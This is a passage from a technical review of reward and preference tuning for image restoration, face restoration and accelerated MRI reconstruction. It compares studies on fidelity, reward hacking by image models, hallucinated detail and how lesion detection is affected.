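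The Qwen judge isn't given the original either, but it brought the model's outputs closer to the original. This is probably because the judge is given the degraded input and rates consistency with it, among other things.

In brief remarks, *OARS* (2026) reports severe reward hacking and lower fidelity after training directly on no-reference scores, and *RefReward-SR* (2026) similarly reports that details drifted further from the input when LPIPS was left out of the reward.

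### Rewards that combine both aims

Few researchers would choose to tune a restoration model on no-reference scores alone, so the more practical question is whether a mixed reward can improve appearance without losing accuracy.

In *FoA-SR*, training on the average of the two rewards raised MUSIQ by 3.1 points, most of the 3.6-point gain from the purely aesthetic reward, and lowered PSNR by less than 0.1 dB. But LPIPS worsened from 0.279 to 0.325, and FID was almost as bad as with the aesthetic reward.

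Cai and colleagues got better results with their sum of eight scores. On RealSR, PSNR rose from 25.15 to 25.23 dB, LPIPS improved from 0.292 to 0.283, and MUSIQ rose from 69.1 to 69.4. These gains are tiny, but nothing got worse. The reason may be that MUSIQ improved less here, since this model moved much less from its starting point.

The largest experiment with a mixed reward is DP2O-SR, for which Wu and colleagues tuned two models. The smaller has 0.8 billion parameters and builds on Stable Diffusion 2, and the larger has 12 billion and builds on FLUX.1. The reward for an output is

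$$R = \frac{0.5}{3}\sum_{\text{full-reference}} \bar s \; + \; \frac{0.5}{6}\sum_{\text{no-reference}} \bar s$$

where the bar again marks a score rescaled within the outputs for one input. The three full-reference scores are LPIPS, TOPIQ-FR and AFINE-FR, and the six no-reference scores include MUSIQ, MANIQA and CLIP-IQA+. Wu and colleagues left out PSNR and SSIM because they consider them poor measures of perceptual quality.

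They also show pictures from models tuned on only one half of the reward. Tuning on full-reference scores alone makes the pictures too smooth, while tuning on no-reference scores alone produces hallucinated detail. The mixed reward gives rich texture and keeps the structure of the original. They illustrate this contrast with a few images and give no measurements for the two single-sided versions.

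With the mixed reward, MUSIQ on RealSR rose by about 3 points in both models, from 70.4 to 73.2 in the smaller and from 69.6 to 72.8 in the larger. Accuracy, measured by PSNR, fell much more in the smaller model (from 23.61 to 22.49 dB) than in the larger (from 23.58 to 23.49 dB). When Algarni and Ju scored the same models with their own code, they got different absolute values but the same pattern, with PSNR falling by 0.9 dB in the smaller model and rising by 0.05 dB in the larger.

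The experiment shows that a gain of 3 points in MUSIQ can come without a large fall in PSNR. It doesn't establish that bigger models can please people without losing accuracy, because the models also have different architectures, and Wu and colleagues selected their training pairs differently. For the larger model they used the top and bottom 4 of 64 outputs instead of 8 of 32.

In the smaller model, the full-reference half of the reward only partly preserved fidelity to the ground truth. LPIPS improved slightly, from 0.415 to 0.405, but TOPIQ-FR got a little worse and AFINE-FR got much worse (from −0.66 to −0.33, where lower is better), even though both were part of the reward. The reward averages nine scores, so it can rise when some of them get worse, as long as the others improve enough. Including a comparison with the ground truth therefore does not guarantee that the tuned model will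 do better on it.

### Less variation between seeds

Tuning also made output quality more consistent. Wu and colleagues restored each RealSR photograph ten times with different seeds, before and after tuning, and measured how much the scores varied. The standard deviation of MUSIQ fell from 1.79 to 0.81 in the smaller model and from 2.15 to 0.93 in the larger. The standard deviation of LPIPS fell by almost half in both. In a related test, the worst output for each input improved more than the average or the best output did.

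They present this as an improvement in reliability, and for a phone camera it surely is, because users want a decent picture on the first try.

But variation between seeds can also warn the user that the input is ambiguous. If a model restores a number plate ten times and one digit varies between 0, 1 and 8, the user can tell that the input doesn't determine that digit. The user loses this warning if the tuned model produces a clean 8 every time from the same input.

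Whether this happened in DP2O-SR is unclear, because Wu and colleagues measured variation in scores, not in content. Ten restorations could all score 73 on MUSIQ and show different digits. The scores may vary less only because tuning removed failures such as smeared faces and stripes across a staircase, and removing those does the user no harm. Some variation in content certainly remained, since the veins in an insect's wing still differ from seed to seed in their pictures after tuning.

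On the other hand, text-to-image models can lose variety under preference tuning, and the wall example shows how a reward could shift nearly all outputs to one answer. An easy way to check for this would be to measure how much the ten outputs differ from each other, instead of how much their scores differ. A better test would use inputs with a known ambiguity, such as small digits, and compare how often each answer appears with how often it is correct. If a model shows an 8 in nine outputs out of ten, the true digit should be an 8 in about 90% of such cases.

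### Human choices without a check on accuracy

Almost all the labels in these experiments came from automatic scores. Algarni and Ju used no human judgments, which they list as a limitation. Their "aesthetic" model is tuned to four formulas and networks whose scores may not match what people would choose.

Cai and colleagues asked ten professionals to rank four restored versions of each of 2,500 image regions, the five largest in each of 500 images. The professionals could also flag a computer-written description that didn't match the picture, and the method used the flagged text to steer the model away from that content. Annotators preferred the tuned model's output to the untuned model's 75.6% of the time on RealSR and 73.6% on DRealSR.

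For the version trained on people's rankings of restored images, however, Cai and colleagues report only how often people preferred it. The PSNR and LPIPS figures are for the version tuned on automatic scores. The only experiment here that trained on such rankings therefore does not show whether they made the model more or less faithful.

User studies in the other papers have a similar gap. Wu and colleagues showed ten people the degraded input and two restorations, and asked which was the best high-quality version of it. The tuned model won 67.5% of the comparisons for the smaller network and 69.5% for the larger, so people preferred the tuned outputs about equally often whether tuning had lowered PSNR by 1.1 dB or 0.1 dB. Qiao and colleagues withheld the originals from their 20 participants, reasoning that real users don't have them either. On artificially degraded photographs, their model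 won 43.6% of the votes against six rivals, although five of those rivals had a PSNR at least 2 dB higher on the full test set.

Qiao and colleagues' reasoning is fair if the aim is to predict what customers will like. But it means the study can't detect plausible false detail, even though the participants were supposed to consider accuracy too.

The test-time method of Li and colleagues leaves even more unmeasured. They use three diffusion models to make 15 variants of a finished restoration, then select the best and worst of all 16 images using the no-reference scores MUSIQ, MANIQA and Q-Align. A further diffusion process moves the restoration toward the best image and away from the worst.

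Li and colleagues report that the winning picture often has finer texture but also unwanted changes in structure, such as a door whose parts have moved, so they let it influence only fine texture. This restriction implies that ranking pictures by the three scores alone often puts an unfaithful one first.

It is hard to say whether the safeguard works, because all 12 of their main comparisons use no-reference scores. They could have reported PSNR or LPIPS, since several of the test collections include the original images. The gains also did not always extend to no-reference scores that were not used in the selection. When they applied the method to OSEDiff's outputs on RealSR, MUSIQ barely changed (69.09 to 69.14) and CLIP-IQA fell from 0.669 to 0.588.

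### What a fall in PSNR can mean

None of these experiments counted invented details. They measured how far the outputs were from the originals, and distance can grow for harmless reasons.

The aesthetic model's 1.8 dB drop in PSNR on RealSR corresponds to a rise in squared error from about 348 to 527. Making every pixel 13 grey levels brighter would add roughly as much error without changing any object, and stronger contrast or a colour shift would also lower PSNR. A brightness shift alone can't explain the results, since SSIM and LPIPS are less sensitive to it and both got much worse. But texture that is harmlessly misplaced, such as blades of grass, would worsen all three metrics.

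Nor does a higher PSNR rule out false detail, since a wrong digit covers so few pixels.

The direct evidence in these papers consists of selected pictures. In a photograph with lettering, Algarni and Ju found that the faithful model kept the shapes of the letters, while the aesthetic model made them sharper but risked changing them. They recommend the faithful version for text, documents, scientific images and anything that involves a person's identity. Ren and colleagues' experiment with SeeSR gives stronger evidence on this point because they scored hallucination directly.

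In some of the pictures, tuning removed false detail. In a photograph of dice that Wu and colleagues show, the untuned FLUX model put a 9 on two dice where the original had a 6, and the tuned model restored both correctly. In another photograph, tuning the smaller model repaired a badly distorted letter "m". Their reward included comparisons with the ground truth, so such corrections are plausible, but they chose these examples themselves. They do not report how many wrong digits and letters tuning corrected across the whole test set, or how many correct ones it made wrong.

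## Experiments that replace a reward which models exploited

Several research groups have found a restoration model exploiting its reward, changed the reward, and retrained the model. Their experiments show what reward hacking looks like in restored images and how much closer to the originals those images can get with a better reward.

### What the exploited rewards produced

*FinPercep-RM* provides the clearest case. It tuned three super-resolution models on CLIP-IQA, a no-reference score that compares a picture with the words "Good photo" and "Bad photo". CLIP-IQA rose for every model on all four test collections, while three other no-reference scores, including MUSIQ, fell every time. LPIPS also got worse on the two collections that include original images. The restored pictures had local artifacts and a "painterly" look. Switching from reward feedback learning to DPO or GRPO didn't help,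 so the fault lay in the reward rather than the training method.

*OARS* describes a similar failure. It first rewarded only the improvement in quality from input to output, as estimated by a vision-language model. The tuned model produced severe artifacts and drifted from its input, yet it had the best no-reference scores of any version compared.

Face restoration models have exploited rewards too. *DiffusionReward* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tuned two of them on a reward model that predicts which restored face people would prefer, and describes two forms of reward hacking. In the more severe form, every face takes on the same painted style, with exaggerated features. In the other, the same blemishes, such as acne marks or a repeated patch of skin texture, appear across faces. *LRPO* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports "fantasy-like textures" when a model is trained without a term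 that pulls the output toward the original.

The table gives one measure of fidelity from each study. The middle column of numbers shows results for the reward or training setup without the repair, which for *RefReward-SR* is the reward without its LPIPS term. Landmark error is the distance between facial landmarks, such as the corners of the eyes, in the restored and original faces. Higher is better for SSIM, and lower is better for the other two measures.

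| Study | Measure | Before tuning | Without the repair | With the repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *OARS* | LPIPS | 0.310 | 0.344 | 0.310 |
| *FinPercep-RM* (DiT4SR model) | LPIPS | 0.319 | 0.332 | 0.302 |
| *RefReward-SR* | LPIPS | 0.338 | 0.403 | 0.320 |
| *DiffusionReward* (DiffBIR model) | Landmark error | 2.27 | 1.88 | 1.86 |
| *LRPO* (DiffBIR model) | SSIM | 0.678 | 0.681 | 0.702 |

In the three super-resolution studies, tuning with the exploited reward made the model less faithful. Replacing the reward removed that decline, and in two of the studies LPIPS ended slightly better than before tuning. In the two face studies, fidelity didn't fall even with the exploited reward, because the training already included other comparisons with the original image.

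Most of what these papers call reward hacking is ugly enough to notice without seeing the original images, such as a face that looks painted or twenty strangers with the same acne. A clean but wrong digit is much harder to notice. The researchers found the reported failures by looking at the pictures and checking other quality scores, and neither method would reliably catch a convincing error. The published cases may therefore reflect which failures are easy to spot more than which are common.

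### Better detection of visible faults

*FinPercep-RM* replaces CLIP-IQA with a reward meant to detect small defects. The new reward adds a network that maps where the picture looks defective, and the overall score depends on that map.

To train it, the researchers restored degraded photographs with diffusion models and pasted parts of each restoration into the original:

$$I_{\text{syn}} = M \odot I_{\text{SR}} + (1-M) \odot I_{\text{GT}}$$

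The mask $M$ is 1 in the pasted region and 0 elsewhere, $I_{\text{SR}}$ is the restoration, and $I_{\text{GT}}$ is the original. They made 30,000 of these composites. The correct map for each composite comes from how it differs from the original in pixel values and in the responses of DINOv3, a vision network. The reward model also learns to score the original above the composite, and the composite above the full restoration.

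Training was unstable when it used the complete reward model from the start, so the researchers began with plain CLIP-IQA and introduced the map over three stages of 10,000 steps each. The DiT4SR model's MUSIQ score on RealSR then rose from 68.1 to 70.9, whereas tuning on CLIP-IQA alone had lowered it to 66.8.

Building this reward model requires originals, but during tuning the reward model receives only the output. It can learn what a twisted window frame looks like, but not that a particular crisp digit is false. Suppose one composite has a false 0 pasted over a true 1, so the correct map marks it as a defect, while another has a genuine 0 that looks the same. The reward model can't tell them apart, so it can at best learn how often such a 0 is wrong.

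*DiffusionReward* fixes the problem by retraining the reward model after every ten training steps. The researchers take fresh outputs from the restoration model and train the reward model to prefer the original images. If acne marks begin to earn high scores, the reward model soon learns that most real faces don't have them. This removed the repeated blemishes.

It also makes the reward model very similar to the discriminator that Ledig and colleagues used, which learned to tell restored images from real photographs. The reward shifts from measuring what people like toward measuring realism. That works well against faces that look painted, but a realistic picture of the wrong person would still score well. The reward model receives a written description of the original, so it might give a lower score when a pair of glasses has vanished, but a description like "a middle-aged man with a beard"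 fits many men.

### Rewards that compare the output with the input

The other common repair is to check whether a restoration agrees with its degraded input. In *OARS* this is the job of COMPASS, a vision-language model that estimates the quality of the input, $Q_{\text{LR}}$, and of the output, $Q_{\text{SR}}$, each from 1 to 5. It also estimates a fidelity $F$ from 0 to 1. The reward is

$$R = F\,Q_{\text{LR}} + F^{\,Q_{\text{LR}}/\gamma}\,(Q_{\text{SR}} - Q_{\text{LR}}), \qquad \gamma = 7$$

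The first term rewards keeping what was already good in the input. The second rewards improvement, but less as fidelity falls. When fidelity is perfect, the two terms add up to the output's own quality score, $Q_{\text{SR}}$.

Suppose a model can restore a photograph in two ways. The cautious version has a fidelity of 0.9 and improves quality by 0.3, while the bold version has a fidelity of 0.7 and improves quality by 0.9. If the input was good, with a quality of 4, the cautious version earns

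$$0.9 \times 4 + 0.9^{4/7} \times 0.3 = 3.60 + 0.28 = 3.88$$

The same calculation for the other cases gives:

| Input | Cautious restoration | Bold restoration |
|---|---|---|
| Good ($Q_{\text{LR}} = 4$) | 3.88 | 3.53 |
| Poor ($Q_{\text{LR}} = 1$) | 1.20 | 1.56 |

A cautious restoration gets a higher reward for the good input and a bold one does for the poor input, although the loss of fidelity and the gain in quality are the same in both rows. The researchers intended this and emphasize the exponent's role, but in this example most of the difference comes from the first term. Lowering fidelity from 0.9 to 0.7 reduces that term by 0.8 for the good input and by only 0.2 for the poor one.

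They tested the formula by adding its parts one at a time, with these results on RealSR:

| Reward | PSNR (dB) | LPIPS | MUSIQ |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (before tuning) | 22.71 | 0.310 | 68.6 |
| Quality gain only | 21.38 | 0.344 | 71.8 |
| Quality gain, scaled by fidelity | 21.89 | 0.332 | 70.9 |
| Full COMPASS reward | 22.36 | 0.310 | 71.4 |

The full reward produced 87% of the gain-only reward's MUSIQ improvement with about a quarter of its PSNR loss, so accuracy still fell slightly.

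The choice of which model to update mattered about as much as the reward formula. The researchers applied reinforcement learning with the COMPASS reward to a general image-editing model that had not yet been trained for super-resolution, then merged the resulting changes into the super-resolution model. When they applied the same reward directly to the super-resolution model, PSNR fell to 21.31 dB, slightly lower than with the gain-only reward.

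They also tried other rewards in the same setup. RALI, a quality score with no fidelity term, lowered PSNR to 20.83 dB. HPSv2, a predecessor of the human-preference score HPSv3, raised PSNR slightly, to 22.91 dB, and left MUSIQ almost unchanged. A reward based on human preference therefore doesn't always reduce fidelity. HPSv2 may have been harmless here because its scores for different restorations of the same picture were nearly equal.

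COMPASS learned to estimate $F$ from artificially degraded photographs, for which the researchers could compute the true value as 1 minus the DISTS distance between output and original. Once trained, it needs only the input and output. The first round of reinforcement learning used the originals to compute fidelity. The second used 800 real low-quality photographs without originals, so it relied on the estimate. In that round, PSNR fell from 22.52 to 22.36 dB while LPIPS improved very slightly, so the estimate seems to have worked well enough to prevent large drift.

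*RefReward-SR* trains a vision-language model to judge each output alongside its low-resolution input. The model learned from about 4,700 sets, each with one input and four high-resolution candidates ranked by people. Annotators were told to mark down candidates that turned a blurry tiger into a cat or a brick wall into smooth concrete. The trained model ordered pairs of candidates the same way as the annotators 85% of the time, about as often as the annotators agreed with each other, compared with 62.5% for LPIPS.

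When the researchers used this judge to tune a super-resolution model, they combined it with DEQA, a no-reference quality score, and LPIPS computed against the original. Without the LPIPS term, tuning raised MUSIQ from 71.7 to 74.6 but moved the outputs further from the originals, as the first table shows. The judge was still part of the reward and kept the rough meaning of the scene, but the finer details changed.

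This is the best evidence here that a check against the input is not enough. It isn't quite conclusive, because DEQA was also pushing the model toward sharper pictures, and a heavier weight on the judge might have preserved the details. But the researchers say that LPIPS contributes most to preserving content.

### Why a false detail can agree with the input

A comparison with the input can reject a detail only if the input contradicts it. The number plates with a 0, a 1 and an 8 would all pass a strict check, and the quality part of the reward would then determine which one gets the highest reward. Suppose the input has a quality of 1.5, the picture with a false 0 has a quality of 3.2, and the picture with the true 1 has a quality of 3.0. If both pictures have a fidelity of 0.8, the COMPASS formula gives the one with the false digit a reward 0.19 higher.

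An estimate like $F$ can do better than a strict check, because the network that makes it can learn which originals are common. At best, it would predict the average fidelity over all the originals that could have produced the input. Much as with the reward for a match in the wall example, this leads to fewer false details overall, but rare true details also disappear.

This makes the leniency toward poor inputs worrying. A very degraded input tends to fit the widest range of originals, so a model can invent the most. The estimate of $F$ is probably least reliable there too, because the input contains the least evidence. The formula therefore requires the least fidelity where errors are hardest to catch. Leniency is still reasonable for old holiday photographs, since a terrible photograph has little quality to preserve and its owner probably wants a big improvement. But a reward for restoring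 number plates should probably require the most fidelity when the input is worst.

Human judges who compare outputs with the input face the same limit. An annotator can object that a brick wall has turned into concrete only if some trace of the bricks survives in the input. Even when annotators notice a change, the instructions in *RefReward-SR* let them rank a realistic picture with altered content above a faithful one with artifacts, if the artifacts bother them more. The candidates sometimes included the original photograph, and annotators preferred the output of one model, LucidFlux, to the original in 14.2% of comparisons.

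The user studies in these papers also judged restorations against the input. For *FinPercep-RM*, 20 people each made 200 comparisons between two restorations, with the low-resolution input on screen. They judged realism separately from fidelity, which meant preserving the identity and structure of the original content. They preferred the tuned DiT4SR model to the untuned one 78.9% of the time for realism and 76.8% for fidelity.

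The fidelity figure is good evidence that the tuned model makes fewer errors that conflict with the input. It can't show whether the model invents fewer details that fit the input, because the raters never saw the originals. The researchers warn that their method may add plausible but false details, and they advise against using its outputs as legal evidence unless an expert has verified them.

In the *OARS* user study, 27 researchers chose the best of four restorations for each of 12 inputs, giving equal weight to appearance and consistency with the input. The tuned model won 47.6% of the votes, and DP2O-SR came second with 27.7%. Twelve inputs are too few to show much about how the models handle any particular kind of detail.

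Only a comparison with the original can directly penalize plausible but false detail, and all of these repairs use originals at some point in training. *FinPercep-RM* uses them only to build the reward model and does not compare restorations with originals while tuning the restoration model. *RefReward-SR* compares every training output with its original through LPIPS, and *OARS* does so only in its first round. Even the strictest of these comparisons only improves the model's guesses on average, and the model still has to guess when it is used.

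### Whether different seeds offer real alternatives

*OARS* also criticizes the usual way of collecting preferences, which is to run one super-resolution model with many random seeds and rank the results. According to the researchers, the input constrains the picture so tightly that changing the seed often gives "mere random texture hallucination rather than genuine structural diversity", which they call pseudo-diversity. If they are right, preference tuning on such outputs mostly teaches a model to favour one invented texture over another.

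The criticism would explain why Algarni and Ju's rankings by faithfulness and by appearance were almost unrelated, since random texture would produce that pattern. But seeds can also change what an image depicts. In DP2O-SR, tuning corrected the numbers on the dice, which suggests that at least some seeds had produced the right number.

As a remedy, *OARS* draws 24 candidates for each input from the general image-editing model, whose outputs vary more. This gave better fidelity than drawing them from the super-resolution model (22.36 against 21.31 dB). However, the two versions also differed in which model was trained, so the comparison doesn't show that variety caused the improvement. A direct test would be to collect many outputs for one input and count how often they differ in something a person could name, such as a digit or the number of windows.

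### Whether a restored face is still the same person

Faces allow a more specific test of fidelity. A face recognition network turns each face into a list of numbers, and the angle between the lists for the restored and original faces measures how much the identity has changed. The angle is 0° for identical faces and roughly 90° for unrelated ones. When someone uses a restored face to identify a suspect, this angle is a more relevant measure of error than PSNR.

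Yao, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Information Asymmetry*, built such a measure into the reward itself. The reward for their model, Pref-Restore, combines three preference scores with identity, LPIPS and landmark terms, and the last three all require the original. The table compares its results with those of the other two face methods:

| Model and tuning method | Identity angle before | Identity angle after | Landmark error before | Landmark error after |
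|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiffBIR, *DiffusionReward* | 35.2° | 30.6° | 2.27 | 1.86 |
| OSEDiff, *DiffusionReward* | 46.2° | 38.4° | 2.89 | 2.41 |
| DiffBIR, *LRPO* | 35.2° | 31.2° | 2.27 | 1.95 |
| Pref-Restore, Yao and colleagues | 55.0° | 51.5° | 5.09 | 4.11 |

Identity improved in every case. The angles for Pref-Restore are larger partly because Yao and colleagues tested it on more severely degraded faces. Its identity result is also somewhat circular, since the reward and the test both use ArcFace face recognition networks.

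These gains don't show that a preference reward alone protects identity, because all three methods also compare the output with the original during training. In *DiffusionReward*, that comparison accounts for most of the reduction in landmark error. With the comparison and a limit on how far the weights could move, but no preference reward, DiffBIR's landmark error fell from 2.27 to 1.96, about three quarters of the full improvement. OSEDiff's error was slightly lower without the reward (2.34) than with the complete method (2.41).

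The reward mostly contributed texture. Without it, DiffBIR's faces were far too smooth and scored 54.7 on MUSIQ, compared with 74.8 for the complete method. The annotators whose choices trained the reward model were told to consider realism first, then richness of detail, and finally agreement with the written description, but they were not asked whether the restored face still looked like the same person.

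The version with the acne marks had almost the same landmark error as the repaired one, because false blemishes don't move landmarks such as the corners of the eyes. Small marks are also hard to control in training. *DiffusionReward* makes two comparisons with the original, but one covers only the coarse content of the image, to leave the model free to explore fine detail. Only the other, LPIPS, could discourage a false scar, and it also covers every hair and pore.

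*LRPO* uses GRPO with a reward that combines the face reward model from *DiffusionReward*, CLIP-IQA and a comparison with the original. Its main repair replaces the usual penalty for drifting from the starting model. During the last steps of removing noise, an extra loss pulls each step toward the one that would lead to the original:

$$\frac{\lVert x^{\text{GT}}_{t-1} - \mu_\theta(x_t) \rVert^2}{2\sigma_t^2}$$

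Here $\mu_\theta(x_t)$ is the model's prediction for the next, less noisy image, $x^{\text{GT}}_{t-1}$ is the original with the right amount of noise added, and $\sigma_t$ is the size of the random variation at that step.

Adding the usual penalty to plain reinforcement learning made fidelity worse, lowering SSIM from 0.685 to 0.675 and raising landmark error from 2.05 to 2.16. This makes sense if the starting model is inaccurate, because staying close to it preserves its mistakes. With the new loss, the strange textures disappeared and SSIM reached 0.702, while landmark error stayed at about 1.95 with or without the loss. In a study, 12 participants preferred the tuned model to the original DiffBIR 72.4% of the time for realism but only 61.9% for fidelity.

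In Pref-Restore, the preference stage improved identity and most quality scores but made the faces as a group less realistic, with FID worsening from 13.9 to 23.7.

Yao and colleagues also report, as an advantage, that their model produces more consistent faces across repeated runs. But a consistent model may return the same wrong face every time. This also applies to the tuned models in DP2O-SR.

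## Medical imaging: what radiologists prefer and what they can diagnose

The evidence so far has come mostly from photographs, where a false detail is often harmless. In a scan, a false detail can lead a doctor to treat a tumour that doesn't exist or miss a real one. Radiologists know what anatomy should look like, so tuning a model on their preferences might be safer than tuning it on the public's.

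How much radiologists' judgments reveal depends on the task. In an appearance study, radiologists rate sharpness, noise and overall quality, or choose the image they prefer. The results show whether doctors would accept a reconstruction, but a convincing false vessel may not lower its rating. In a detection study, radiologists or a computer program look for disease, and researchers check the findings against a reference standard. This can reveal lesions that the reconstruction hid or invented, at least for the diseases in the sample. In a tuning study, researchers train a model on clinicians' choices. This can show whether the model can learn those choices, but measuring the effect on diagnosis requires a detection study afterwards.

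### What a fast scan leaves out

An MRI scanner measures how strongly the signal from the body varies at different spatial frequencies, from broad gradients to fine edges. It records these measurements in a table called k-space, one line at a time, which is slow. Heckel, Jacob and colleagues (2024) explain in *Deep learning for accelerated and robust MRI reconstruction* that many scans save time by skipping lines. A scan with fourfold acceleration, for example, measures a quarter of them. The remaining data, they note, often fit more than one image, which is also the problem with enlarging a small photograph.

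For training, researchers usually delete most of the lines from a fully sampled scan and use the full scan as the ground truth. According to Heckel and colleagues, the best models in two large competitions (2020 and 2024) were all trained end to end to map measurements to images. Such training normally rewards closeness to the full scan and involves no human preferences.

CT scanners use X-rays, and the usual reduction is in radiation dose. A lower dose makes the measurements noisier instead of leaving some of them out.

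### False structures in the 2020 fastMRI challenge

Muckley, Riemenschneider and colleagues (2021) describe the best-known test of learned MRI reconstruction, a public competition, in *Results of the 2020 fastMRI Challenge for Machine Learning MR Image Reconstruction*. They gave entrants 6,405 brain scans for development and held back the full data for 894 others. Eight groups submitted 19 entries across three tracks. One track used fourfold acceleration and another eightfold. The third also used fourfold acceleration, but its scans came from machines whose manufacturers were not represented in the training data.

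The organizers chose three finalists in each track by SSIM, which compares images patch by patch. Six radiologists with 9 to 16 years of experience then ranked the finalists on six cases per track, including tumours, strokes and the after-effects of surgery. They ranked how well each reconstruction showed the abnormality, with the full scan available for comparison. In the previous year's challenge, radiologists had judged overall image quality.

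The radiologists' rankings mostly agreed with SSIM. In 16 of the 18 cases, the finalist with the highest SSIM also had the best average rank. This is weaker evidence for SSIM than it sounds, because the AIRS Medical team won all three tracks on both measures, so the agreement is largely due to one superior model. SSIM was less informative when scores were close. At fourfold acceleration, the ATB team scored 0.960 and the Neurospin team 0.959, but the radiologists put Neurospin ahead, with an average rank of 1.94 against 2.22. The radiologists also disagreed a good deal with one another. On a scale where 1 means identical rankings, their agreement was 0.46 in the fourfold track and 0.39 in the eightfold track.

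Several reconstructions with high SSIM scores contained anatomy that the patient did not have. One fourfold entry showed a false blood vessel, possibly because surgical staples had distorted the signal. An eightfold entry added a bright line that looked like a cleft filled with cerebrospinal fluid and blurred the edge of a tumour-like mass. An entry in the third track added what looked like a large vessel or a groove in the brain's surface.

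In other examples, a network turned an abnormality into something resembling normal anatomy. This may be the more dangerous error, because a radiologist might order another scan after seeing an odd vessel but has no reason to when the brain looks normal.

The finalists trained their networks on SSIM or on a mixture of a similar score and average pixel error, not on a preference reward, and their descriptions mention no discriminator. These errors therefore show that a model can invent detail without preference tuning or explicit training for realism. For at least one image, Muckley and colleagues suspect that an early part of the network created an artefact and later parts turned it into a plausible structure.

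The competition also showed how a full-reference score can reward something irrelevant to diagnosis. The full scans had noise in the empty air around the head, and SSIM counted any departure from that noise as an error. One team set the air to almost zero, as most people would prefer, and lost about 0.3 in SSIM. In the 2019 challenge, a team had trained a separate network to put the noise back, which raises the score but adds no information about the patient.

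A ranking also always puts some entry first, even when none is good enough to use. Several radiologists said that none of the images in the eightfold and third tracks would be acceptable in practice, but they could not show this by ranking them. DPO would have the same weakness, because the tidier of two reconstructions would count as the winner even if both hid the tumour.

### How to map invented detail

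Muckley and colleagues had no automatic way to measure hallucination, and an ordinary map of the differences between reconstruction and full scan mixes it with noise and other errors. Bhadra, Kelkar and colleagues (2021), in *On Hallucinations in Tomographic Image Reconstruction*, proposed a way to separate them. They split an image $\theta$ into two parts:

$$\theta = \theta_{\text{meas}} + \theta_{\text{null}}$$

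The measurement part, $\theta_{\text{meas}}$, is what one can recover reliably from the data. The null part, $\theta_{\text{null}}$, is everything the scanner did not record or recorded too weakly to distinguish from noise. A reconstruction method has to fill in the null part from what it has learned about other images.

Suppose the camera that averages four pixels into one photographs a block with values 200, 0, 200, 0. It records 100. The measurement part of the block is 100, 100, 100, 100, and the null part is the stripe pattern +100, −100, +100, −100. If a network restores the block as 0, 200, 0, 200, the restored block has the correct measurement part, but every sign in its null part is reversed.

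Bhadra and colleagues define the hallucination map of the null part as

$$\hat\theta^{\,\text{HM}}_{\text{null}} = \mathbf{1}(\hat\theta_{\text{null}}) \odot (\hat\theta_{\text{null}} - \theta_{\text{null}})$$

where a hat marks the reconstruction and $\odot$ multiplies pixel by pixel. The factor $\mathbf{1}(\hat\theta_{\text{null}})$ is 1 wherever the reconstruction has added something to the null part, and 0 elsewhere. For the reversed stripes, the map is −200, +200, −200, +200. For a plain grey block of 100s, it is zero everywhere, although every pixel is wrong by 100. The definition therefore treats a blur as missing information and reversed stripes as invention.

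A companion map compares the measurement part of the reconstruction with a stable estimate computed directly from the data. A hospital could compute this map for any patient to see where a reconstruction contradicts the scanner's measurements, but it would be blank for the reversed stripes. The null map would reveal them, but computing it requires the true image, so it is useful in research but not in patient care.

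The null map also marks a harmless texture error and a false vessel in the same way. Bhadra and colleagues propose a version tailored to a particular diagnostic task, but finding out whether such errors would mislead doctors still requires a detection study.

### Higher scores without better detection

Van Lohuizen, Roest and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing deep learning reconstruction for faster prostate MRI*, ran such a study with a computer program in place of most of the readers. Studying the effects of hallucinations requires many cases because hallucinations are uncommon. The team estimates that a radiologist would need two to three weeks to read what the program processed in under half an hour.

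The study used scans of 1,535 men from three Dutch hospitals, with part of the data deleted to imitate fourfold and eightfold acceleration. One network, trained to maximize SSIM, reconstructed the images. Another, trained only on full scans, was used to look for lesions that radiologists had marked as likely to be significant cancer. For comparison, the study included a plain reconstruction, which converts the remaining data into an image without machine learning.

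They measured detection by the area under a curve showing the share of lesions found as the permitted number of false alarms rises from 0.1 to 2.5 per patient. A perfect detector would score 2.4, so dividing the area by 2.4 gives the average share of lesions found. On the 306 test scans, the results were:

| Image | SSIM | Detection area | Average share of lesions found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full scan | 1 | 1.58 | 66% |
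| Fourfold, plain | 0.68 | 1.29 | 54% |
| Fourfold, learned | 0.78 | 1.33 | 55% |
| Eightfold, plain | 0.51 | 0.95 | 40% |
| Eightfold, learned | 0.67 | 1.12 | 47% |

At fourfold acceleration, the learned reconstruction raised SSIM considerably, but the program found hardly any more lesions in its images than in the plain ones, a difference well within chance. Detection was significantly worse on both sets of images than on the full scan.

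The learned eightfold image has about the same SSIM as the plain fourfold image (0.67 against 0.68), but the program found fewer lesions in it. Judged by SSIM, the network had made up for the loss of half the data, but it had not recovered the information the program needed to detect lesions.

Detection was slightly better with the learned reconstruction than with the plain image from the same data at both speeds, so the loss cannot be attributed to the reconstruction itself. Most of the harm came from the missing measurements, and the network improved the look of the image without undoing that harm. The danger is that a radiologist may trust the improved image more than the plain one, whose poor appearance serves as a warning.

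Van Lohuizen and colleagues also classified whole patients instead of single lesions. At fourfold acceleration, the program still flagged 84% of patients with a suspicious lesion, the same as with full scans, but it also flagged 46% of patients without one, up from 25%. In one example, the reconstruction produced a faint break in the brightness of the tissue, which the program flagged as a lesion. In another, a lesion visible in the full scan disappeared in the reconstruction.

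The main doubt is whether the program makes the same mistakes a doctor would. It was trained without any reconstructed images, so an unfamiliar texture might cause errors even if every lesion were still visible. Van Lohuizen and colleagues deliberately didn't retrain it. They argue that radiologists don't retrain for each new technique either, and that retraining might teach the program to overlook the errors they wanted to measure.

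The researchers checked the program against one experienced radiologist on 30 cases, the 15 in which reconstruction had changed the program's output the most and the 15 in which it had changed it the least. The radiologist judged whether each reconstruction was consistent with the full scan. Agreement between the program and the radiologist, measured by Cohen's kappa (0 is chance, 1 is perfect), was 0.2 at fourfold acceleration and 0.4 at eightfold. The confidence interval for the fourfold result included zero. This is rather weak support for using the program in place of a radiologist, since these extreme cases should have been the easiest to tell apart.

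Two other features of the study limit how far its numbers apply. The lesions were ones that radiologists had rated as suspicious on MRI, not cancers confirmed by biopsy. The researchers also lacked the raw data from the scanner's multiple coils, which a commercial reconstruction would use, so they simulated the acceleration from finished images.

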